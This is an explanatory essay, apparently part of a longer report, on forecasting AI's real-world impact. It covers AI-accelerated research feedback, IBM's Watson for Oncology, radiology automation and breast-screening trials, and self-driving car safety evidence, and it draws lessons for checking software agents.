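Here *r* is the return to research, *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *c* converts better algorithms into points on that index. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so *r* is 1. They estimate that *c* is 6.5, meaning the index rises 6.5 points when efficiency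 rises by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit of natural logarithm). The condition is then met if *e* exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

Suppose a company's algorithms become twice as efficient, which adds about 4.5 points to its models' scores. If *r* is 1, the company needs twice as much research effort to keep improving at the same rate. The better models provide that doubling by themselves if each point adds about 15% to research effort, and progress accelerates if each point adds more.

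To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering. If AI has since made research four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. They think this is very likely an overestimate. At 9% per point, doubling the efficiency of algorithms multiplies research effort by only about 1.5, so progress slows unless the company adds people or chips.

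Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required about a twelvefold gain. Anthropic's staff later reported an average gain of that size from the company's best internal model. But METR considers their answers very weak evidence, and the required gain is larger if that model scores higher than Opus 4.8.

The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, including 2.5-fold for the initial training of the largest models and tenfold for model development as a whole. If research effort still triples each year, the threshold is about 18% using the first estimate and 7% using the second, so a gain of 9% would exceed only the lower one. However, research effort has probably grown faster than that since companies began running so many agents, and faster growth would raise the threshold.

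Another method in the same paper suggests that the feedback is still too weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite data implying that one more index point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running AI gives *e*. Even at 30%, *e* would reach 15% only if this share were about half. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no data on the share but think it is still low.

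Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest points probably added more than the first. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that its researchers found them increasingly worth running.

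Any acceleration of AI research by AI could be brief if AI improves only some of the algorithms involved. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even unlimited progress on that process alone could not make training more than twice as efficient as it was originally.

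Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow capabilities than in the broad ones that matter for most of the economy. Progress could be very fast in software and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, but slow in messier work. Benchmark scores would then rise faster than before, while AI's value to a hospital or a payroll firm would grow much more slowly. But advances in narrow capabilities could also speed up progress in other work, for example if agents used in AI research discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

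## Medicine: Watson for Oncology and radiology

Hospitals have to consider patient safety, regulators and insurers before using a new AI model, whereas an AI company can use its own model the day it finishes training. Two forecasts about medical AI from the 2010s are now old enough to check. IBM promoted Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, as a way to bring expert care to patients everywhere, and sold it without showing that its recommendations improved care. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon outperform radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. AI became very good at finding some diseases in images, but hospitals wanted more radiologists than before.

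### From a television quiz to cancer care

In February 2011, IBM's Watson computer beat two former champions at the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. To answer a clue, Watson searched a large store of text for a fact that the show's writers had already checked. IBM wanted to use the technology commercially. In 2012 it made a deal with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, for the hospital's doctors to train a version that would advise on treatment.

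Winning the quiz was poor evidence about Watson for Oncology. Experts often disagree about cancer treatment, unlike quiz answers, and the best choice may never become clear. The product also made little use of the ability that had won the quiz. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, explains that the hospital's doctors decided which facts about a patient mattered and what Watson should recommend. Watson searched the medical literature only for background reading to accompany the recommendations.

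Watson did not learn from patients' outcomes either, so it could not discover that a treatment the doctors favored worked badly. At a training session on bladder cancer, three specialists had to choose colors for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, even though one of them objected that there was little evidence to go on. A lead trainer, Andrew Seidman, defended such choices because doctors who rarely see a particular cancer could benefit from his colleagues' experience. That is a reasonable case for sharing expert opinion, but IBM promised more in its marketing. One of its sales representatives claimed that Watson could find "even new approaches" to treatment.

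STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes presentations that Andrew Norden, IBM's deputy chief health officer for Watson, gave in mid-2017. According to the presentations, one or two doctors had trained Watson for each type of cancer, using invented patients whose number ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that old records don't always reflect the newest standards of care and that invented cases can cover more treatments. Some experts told STAT that training on invented patients could work if they were representative of real ones, but one of these experts wanted to see evidence that they were.

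The presentations also mention several unsafe recommendations. For a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab, a drug that carries a warning about fatal bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering believed this case was part of a system test and did not involve a real patient, and the documents don't mention any harm to patients. Fortune (2018) quotes IBM's reply that the report was not "an accurate or timely representation", and IBM told STAT that it had updated the software 11 times in the previous year. A few bad recommendations aren't enough to estimate how often Watson was wrong, so researchers needed a standard to compare it with.

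### What agreement with doctors measures

Most studies of Watson for Oncology used doctors' own decisions as the standard and reported concordance, the share of cases in which Watson and the doctors agreed. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, discusses a prominent example from India, in which Watson agreed with a hospital's specialist panel on 93% of breast cancers. The panel had reconsidered its decisions to allow for newer treatments, but only in cases where it first disagreed with Watson, so this second review could raise the rate but not lower it.

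HMP Global Learning Network describes an earlier report on the same 638 cases, with 90% agreement overall, 80% for cancers that had not spread and 45% for those that had. An overall rate can't be higher than both group rates, so either one of the figures is a mistake or the report used a looser definition of agreement for the overall rate than for the two groups.

The choice of definition makes a large difference. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies from China, India and South Korea. Seven of these, with 1,738 cases, recorded how Watson had classified the treatment the doctors chose.

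| Watson's classification of the doctors' choice | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Recommended | 55.2% |
| For consideration | 28.9% |
| Not recommended | 9.6% |
| Not available in Watson | 6.3% |

Counting the first two rows as agreement gives a rate of 84%, and counting only the first gives 55%. Under the looser definition, a program that listed every treatment as worth considering would score 100%.

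Even perfect agreement under the strict definition would not show that Watson was useful, because a program that always agrees with doctors never changes a treatment. Watson could improve treatment only when it recommended a better option than the doctor had chosen and the doctor adopted it. Low agreement is also hard to interpret. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites a Chinese review in which Watson and the doctors agreed on 79% of breast cancers. It gives economic constraints as the main reason for disagreement. A Danish hospital found agreement of about 33% and decided not to buy the system, but the agreement rate doesn't show whose choices were better.

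IBM knew this evidence was weak. In one presentation, Norden described the studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely" and warned that a rigorous study could embarrass the company or damage its business.

A later study, *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), used a better method. It paired Watson's recommendations with the treatments that doctors at a hospital in Bangkok had given without seeing those recommendations. When the two differed, a panel of the hospital's cancer specialists judged both without knowing which was Watson's. The totals for all 313 pairs are below.

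| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same treatment, or both equally acceptable | 187 |
| Watson's option better | 37 |
| The doctors' option better | 61 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

"Better" here means that the panel either preferred one of two acceptable options or found only one acceptable. The doctors had chosen an unacceptable treatment in 47 pairs. Always following Watson would have raised that number to 75. Some of Watson's advice was useful, but doctors needed to know when to ignore it. If they had switched to Watson's option only in the pairs where it alone was acceptable, the number would have fallen to 28.

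The study has biases in both directions. The panel considered a treatment acceptable if it followed the hospital's own practice, which favored the doctors. Suwanvecho and colleagues excluded cases where Watson's options were unavailable in Thailand, which favored Watson. Several of them also worked for IBM. The study is still evidence against the idea that Watson chose better treatments than those doctors did.

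### Whether hospitals held Watson back

IBM could argue that Watson's technology worked and that it failed because hospitals were slow to use it. A separate project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston gives this some support. The hospital signed a contract with IBM in 2012 to build its own treatment adviser. A University of Texas audit, described in the technology magazine CIO, found that the project had cost $62 million, with almost $40 million going to IBM and more than $21 million to the consulting firm PwC. The hospital extended IBM's contract 12 times and expanded the project from one type of leukemia to several, and then to lung cancer. In September 2016 the system was still not in clinical use, and IBM agreed that it was not ready for patients.

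Some of the trouble was organizational. MD Anderson changed its electronic records system in 2016, and nobody updated the adviser to work with the new one. But Lynda Chin, who had led the project, told STAT about problems with the technology too. Her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to handle the abbreviations and errors in medical records. She also thought that even 10,000 lung cancer patients would be too few to find out which kinds of patient respond to which treatment.

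The audit covered contracts and purchasing, and the auditors explicitly gave no opinion on how well the system worked, so it doesn't show which problems mattered most. IBM told the Wall Street Journal that the first pilot had been a success, and pointed out that the project was separate from Watson for Oncology.

Slow adoption is a poor explanation for Watson for Oncology's failure, because many hospitals adopted it. By IBM's count, 230 were using it in 2018. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' information. On the day STAT visited, Watson recommended a chemotherapy for a lung cancer patient that the doctors had already identified. According to Norden's presentations, one of the hospital's doctors told IBM that they had bought it "for marketing" and couldn't use it for most cases. Many doctors in India and Southeast Asia, however,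 said that Watson saved time and helped more patients get good care. Hospitals with few specialists may well have benefited, but IBM had no completed study of the effects on patients when STAT investigated in 2017.

The inference from test scores to economic change therefore failed at an early step for Watson for Oncology, because its makers never showed that it had the ability they were selling. Hospitals adopted it without that evidence, so the number of hospitals using a medical AI system is poor evidence that it works.

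In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics assets of Watson Health, the division that sold Watson for Oncology. The reported price was more than $1 billion, and the sale did not include the core Watson technology (Ridley, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). The division had reportedly been losing money on annual revenue of about $1 billion (SiliconANGLE, *IBM sells assets from Watson Health business to Francisco Partners*, 2022). Because the division sold many other products, the sale is stronger evidence about IBM's health business as a whole than about Watson for Oncology.

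### Hinton's forecast and the demand for radiologists

In 2016, Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Radiology looked like an easy target because the images are already digital, much of the work is recognizing patterns, and researchers can often check the answers. A year later, CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists in a test run by its developers.

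In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, 2025), Mousa compares such results with the job market. By that year, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, about three quarters of all its medical AI devices. Yet US training programs in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 positions in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were at record highs. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over the same decade, so most of that increase was inflation.

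These figures contradict the prediction that hospitals would no longer need new radiologists. They don't show that AI had no effect, because demand was rising for other reasons, including an aging population, and demand might have risen faster without AI. The shortage also shows how risky Hinton's advice was. Applied Radiology's *Academic Radiologists Look for Help from AI to Meet Demands* (2025) describes university departments that have to take time from research and teaching to interpret scans. Radiologists train for years after medical school, so if programs had closed in 2016, hospitals would now have far fewer radiologists and no quick way to train more.

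### Why accurate models replaced so little work

A model that is accurate on its developers' images can be much less accurate on images from other hospitals, because hospitals use different scanners and record their data differently. Mousa reports that accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points. Developers often don't test for this. Among models from 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

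The choice of images can also make a test too easy. Developers usually leave out blurred or badly angled images and cases where experts disagree on the diagnosis. This leaves the cases that doctors already diagnose best. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because they cause bright streaks in the image. A person who knew about the operation would be unlikely to make that error.

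Most models also do just one task on one type of image, such as checking chest scans for broken ribs. A radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of Americans' scans. A hospital could own many accurate models and still need a radiologist to look at nearly every image. This may be the easiest obstacle for better AI to remove, because a single general model could check for many diseases at once.

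Doctors working with a model don't always correct its mistakes. Software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) did well in trials in the 1990s. The FDA approved it in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010, radiologists used it for about 74% of US mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, the clinics that introduced the software performed 20% more biopsies (removals of tissue for testing) without finding more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

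A small trial from 2004 suggests one reason why the mammography software did not produce better results. Specialists who saw the software's marks found barely half of the cancers, while another group found 68% in the same images without the marks. The difference was largest when the software had missed the cancer, so doctors may have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that the image was clear. The software spread quickly because Medicare paid for it, but as with Watson for Oncology, getting it adopted was easier than getting better results from it.

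### Rules and insurance

If doctors rely too much on imperfect software, a hospital might want to use a very accurate model without a doctor. US rules make this difficult. When a doctor reads every image, the maker only has to show that its software performs as well as products already on the market. Software used without a doctor must also detect images it can't handle and give no result for them.

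IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage caused by diabetes, is one of the few products authorized to work alone. It can be used only on adults not already diagnosed with the condition, and the photographs must meet a minimum resolution. If glare or poor focus spoils an image, the software must stop and refer the patient to a specialist. These restrictions make it safer, but they also mean clinics still need people for difficult cases.

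Insurers are another obstacle. Diagnostic errors lead to about a third of US malpractice payouts, and one fault in a program could harm many patients before anyone noticed. Many policies therefore cover only interpretations that a licensed doctor has reviewed. The maker of IDx-DR gets around this by agreeing to pay for damages its software causes when a clinic has followed the instructions. A company confident in its model could make the same promise for other kinds of scan, so the insurance obstacle depends partly on how much makers trust their own products.

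Makers also need new approval when they retrain a model, so hospitals may be using software that is much worse than the best available. The FDA's caution harms patients if the newer model would catch more disease, but the mammography software shows why the FDA might want evidence from ordinary clinics first.

### The rest of the job and the demand for scans

Even an AI that read images perfectly would replace only part of what radiologists do. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on other work, such as supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors and teaching. If AI did all the reading instantly and nothing else changed, radiologists would need 64% as much time for the same number of patients, so each could handle about 1.6 times as many.

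The 36% may be too low for many radiologists today. A reader commenting on Mousa's article points out that the study covered only hospital staff, while many radiologists now work from home and have almost no contact with patients. If reading takes 90% of a radiologist's time, the same calculation gives a factor of ten. AI could therefore threaten remote radiologists' jobs while barely affecting their colleagues in hospitals.

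When radiologists work faster, other doctors also have more reason to order scans. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. The median wait for an emergency patient's X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 in departments that made the change. Doctors responded by ordering more scans, including whole-body CT scans for accident victims, which had been rare. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%, and Mousa writes that no radiologists lost their jobs.

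Scanning improved in other ways over the same period, so digital images may not have caused all of the growth. Demand also cannot grow enough to match every gain in speed. If one radiologist could do the work of ten, the number of scans would have to grow tenfold to keep everyone employed. The history of digital images is therefore weak evidence about near-complete automation, though it is good evidence about moderate gains.

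Mousa expects other complex professional jobs to follow the same pattern, with more human work at first. She contrasts them with content moderation, where machines make 94% of the decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. Another reader replies that rules and payment explain more about radiology than growing demand does, so AI could affect professions without such protection, such as software development, quite differently. Evidence from radiology can't separate these explanations, because radiologists have had both protection and growing demand.

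### Randomized trials in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden is strong evidence that newer AI systems can help in ordinary clinics, even though the mammography software of the 1990s might suggest otherwise. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or medium scores, and two read those with the highest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

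| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Some cancers grow too slowly to ever harm the patient, so finding more of them isn't always a benefit. This makes the last row, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, important. Cancers that come to light between screenings include the ones that radiologists missed, and there were no more of them with AI. The small difference in AI's favor could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore gives better evidence that radiologists can safely do much less reading than that AI prevents dangerous cancers.

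The saving may be smaller elsewhere. The trial took place in one part of Sweden with one AI system, and the loss of accuracy at new hospitals is a reason to repeat the trial in other places. Much of the saving came from dropping the second reader, but in the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram already. Working hours also fall by a smaller proportion than the number of readings, since the images that still need two readers are probably the harder ones.

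Under the generous assumption that AI cut the time for reading every kind of scan by 44%, radiologists who spend 36% of their time reading would save about 16% of their working time. A 19% increase in the number of scans would use up that saving, and the number of scans per insured American grew by three times that much between 2000 and 2008. AI can therefore perform very well in a trial without reducing the number of radiologists that hospitals need.

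In May 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. MASAI supports this narrower claim for breast screening. But the narrower claim is not enough to support his advice that medical schools stop training radiologists, because the need for radiologists also depends on what else they do and how many more scans doctors will order.

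Some radiologists agree with him about the direction. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) quotes Andrew Moriarity, who thinks that medicine will "get there" but is much closer to 2010 than to 2026 when compared with self-driving cars, which in their early days needed twice as many people as an ordinary car.

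## Self-driving cars

Moriarity treats self-driving cars as a technology that arrived late but did arrive when he places radiology closer to where they were in 2010 than in 2026. Five vehicles crossed 132 miles of desert without human help in 2005, but the general public could not hail a driverless car until 2020, when Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a service in part of the Phoenix area. By 2026 Waymo was selling more than 500,000 driverless rides a week.

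### Races and missed dates

DARPA, a US military research agency, held three contests for driverless vehicles. In March 2004, 15 finalists competed for $1 million on a desert route from California to Nevada. No one won the prize because no vehicle finished, and the best travelled a little over seven miles. In October 2005, according to DARPA (2014), five of the 195 teams that had entered completed a 132-mile course. Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours. The Urban Challenge of November 2007 took place on a former air force base, where vehicles had to merge, park and cross intersections among other moving cars. DARPA counted six finishers.

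Self-driving cars went from covering seven miles of desert to driving in simulated city traffic in less than four years, so people understandably expected further progress to follow quickly. Congress had authorized the first prize with the ultimate goal of making a third of ground military forces autonomous by 2015, according to Wikipedia's *DARPA Grand Challenge*. The military did not come close to meeting that goal. Company executives then made their own forecasts.

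| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Google co-founder Sergey Brin: ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
| August 2016 | Ford: a car without a steering wheel or pedals will be in commercial ride-hailing service in 2021 | Ford never launched one, and in 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, which was developing the system |
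| November 2017 | General Motors: a large-scale robotaxi service will start in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road in 2020 | Tesla began paid rides in Austin in June 2025, with a few cars and an employee in the passenger seat |

Brin's forecast came closest to being right. Waymo gave some members of the public rides in 2017, though an employee, called a safety driver, was ready to take over. Ford and General Motors eventually left the robotaxi business, so a company can be roughly right about a technology and still be badly hurt by acting on its forecast.

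### Why a good demonstration proved little

Most driving is easy, and most of the danger comes from situations that drivers rarely meet. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research organization RAND, puts the US traffic death rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles. A car can handle thousands of ordinary trips well and still mishandle a flooded street or a police officer waving traffic the wrong way. A demonstration on a chosen route includes few such situations.

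Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) point out that federal safety standards for cars did not address automated driving, so a self-driving car could meet all of them and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall".

Mistakes are also hard to correct in time. A programmer can review an AI agent's fix before using it, but a driving error in traffic may have to be corrected within a second or two. A safety driver can catch some errors, but a taxi company that pays one saves nothing on wages. Robotaxis therefore had to become reliable enough to run without one before they could bring their main economic benefit.

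For years the most widely reported measure of progress was the disengagement count. California required companies that tested self-driving cars to report how often the system gave up control or the safety driver took over. Companies had some discretion over which takeovers to report, and they could improve their figures by driving on easier roads. The count treated a harmless hesitation the same as a near-collision. A system also looked worse with a cautious safety driver than with an inattentive one.

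Even an honestly reported count of disengagements would have revealed little about deaths. Human drivers cause about one death every 92 million miles. A system with one disengagement every 10,000 miles would have about 9,200 disengagements over that distance, and whether it was safer than human drivers would depend on how many of those would have killed someone without a takeover. Companies could learn more by working out afterwards what the car would have done if no one had taken over. Kalra and Paddock note that developers did this, but the published totals left out the results.

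### How many miles a proof takes

Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. They began with the easiest case, in which nobody dies during the test. Let *R* be the chance of driving one mile without a death. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is *R*ⁿ. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as people, *R* would be 1 − 0.0000000109. To be 95% confident that they are no worse, the test has to be long enough that cars this dangerous would get through it without a death only 5% of the time:

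*R*ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*) ≈ −2.996 / −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 self-driving cars traveling day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. No self-driving fleet was that large in 2016. Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

By the same formula, one car completing the 132-mile desert race without failing shows, with 95% confidence, only that it fails less often than about once every 44 miles. Even that overstates the evidence, because every car drove the same course, set by the organizers, and people remember the cars that finished.

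A single death during testing raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Showing that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer if the difference is small. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a system with a death rate 20% below the human rate would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. Their hypothetical fleet would take about 500 years to drive that far. They conclude that developers cannot prove safety by test-driving before they release the cars, and that pilot services might have to provide part of the evidence.

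The result depends on the human death rate, which has risen. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022, which would reduce the minimum from 275 million to about 224 million miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others relied on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million figure, because Kalra and Paddock didn't use a bell curve for it, and it matters little for the 11 billion figure, because they expect nearly 100 deaths over that distance.

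A more important objection, from a safety researcher in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, is that the calculation assumes nobody knows anything about the car except its mileage. Developers also have evidence from engineering checks and other tests, so the researcher prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had. That could lower the number of miles needed, but only to the extent that the earlier evidence is reliable.

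A large safety advantage also takes far fewer miles to demonstrate than a small one. A system that really caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have an 87% chance of passing the same test after about 580 million miles, a distance at which the test allows two deaths.

### Two crashes

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. People supervising a system that usually works may stop watching closely, like the radiologists who trusted the absence of a mark on a mammogram.

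On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then started to pull over, which is usually sensible after a collision, but the woman was underneath and it dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing safety and accusing the company of misrepresenting what its cars could do. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

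At the end of 2023, Waymo was giving rides in only a few places, so an observer could reasonably have concluded that robotaxis were failing.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo has grown quickly since then. It had announced its first million miles with no human driver in early 2023 (Waymo, 2023), and by June 2026 the total was 271.3 million. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 metropolitan areas with driverless rides. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, citing TechCrunch, reports that paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026.

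Even this growth fell short of a simple extrapolation. Weekly rides had grown from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* suggested that at this rate they could reach a million by early 2026. The earlier figures imply a doubling about every five months, but the next doubling took at least eight. The service is also still small compared with all travel. California, with some 39 million people, had about 51,000 rides a day in September, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

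The safety evidence is much stronger than it was at the time of the RAND study. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the parts of five cities where it operates, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
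| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 85% to 99%. The second row depends on an estimate that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

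Waymo's staff have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes one that covers 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes, so the advantage has lasted while the distance driven grew almost fortyfold. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, the study found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars. Waymo took part in all this research but publishes the data so that others can check the results.

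The human average in these comparisons includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. The figures leave out freeways and don't adjust for time of day. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. Its 271.3 million miles are close to RAND's minimum, but that minimum applies only if there are no deaths, and it is based on the national death rate rather than the rate on city streets.

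Freeways have been a weak point for Waymo. The company began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. It stopped in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and resumed in July. On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. It says the construction-zone encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions.

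Self-driving software can perform very well on average and still fail repeatedly in one unusual situation. Three cars that run the same software and make the same mistake together also pose a different risk from three people who make mistakes independently.

Other limits affect how far and how cheaply the service can spread. The cars can contact a remote worker when they can't handle a situation, and Waymo credits this help with allowing it to grow safely, so the service still needs some human labor, though less than before. Passengers can travel only inside areas that the company has mapped and approved. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion of these areas in October. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, so the fare for each paid mile has to cover almost two miles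 of driving.

Waymo's American rivals are well behind. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) names Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, and reports that federal regulators opened an investigation of Tesla's Cybercab a day after its launch in Austin. China has services comparable in size to Waymo's. Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, and Pony.ai and WeRide also operate there. Companies still make bold forecasts. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that the truck company Aurora plans to have 30,000 driverless trucks on US highways by 2030, but aimed to add only 200 by the end of 2026.

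### How far the case applies to software

The forecasts about self-driving cars were mainly wrong about timing, whereas Hinton's forecast about radiologists also misjudged how much of their job was reading images. Someone who inferred from the Urban Challenge that driverless taxis were nearly ready would have been about 13 years early, but concluding from the missed dates of 2019 to 2021 that they would never arrive would also have been wrong, and would have been disproved sooner. A missed date is good evidence against the forecaster's method but weak evidence about whether the technology will eventually work.

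AI that writes software should need less time between demonstration and use than self-driving cars, because people can often catch and undo its errors. The payroll firm might therefore find an agent worth using even if it fails half the time, whereas a car isn't safe to drive unsupervised if it fails once in 10,000 miles. This makes driving a poor guide to how soon AI will begin to help programmers.

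The self-driving case is a better guide to when a firm can stop checking an AI agent's work. Some software errors, such as deleting a database or paying wages to the wrong people, are as irreversible as a crash, and the RAND formula applies to them too. Suppose the payroll firm wants 95% confidence that an agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than one payroll run in 10,000. It would need about 30,000 runs without a serious mistake. Perfect results on a benchmark of 500 tasks would show only that the failure rate is below about one in 167, even if the tasks were a fair sample of the firm's work.

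The firm has one advantage over a car company, because it can replay years of old payrolls on a copy of its system without harming anyone. It could finish 30,000 trial runs far sooner than a fleet could drive 275 million miles. But old payrolls include only the unexpected cases that have already occurred, and next year's tax rules may create new ones.
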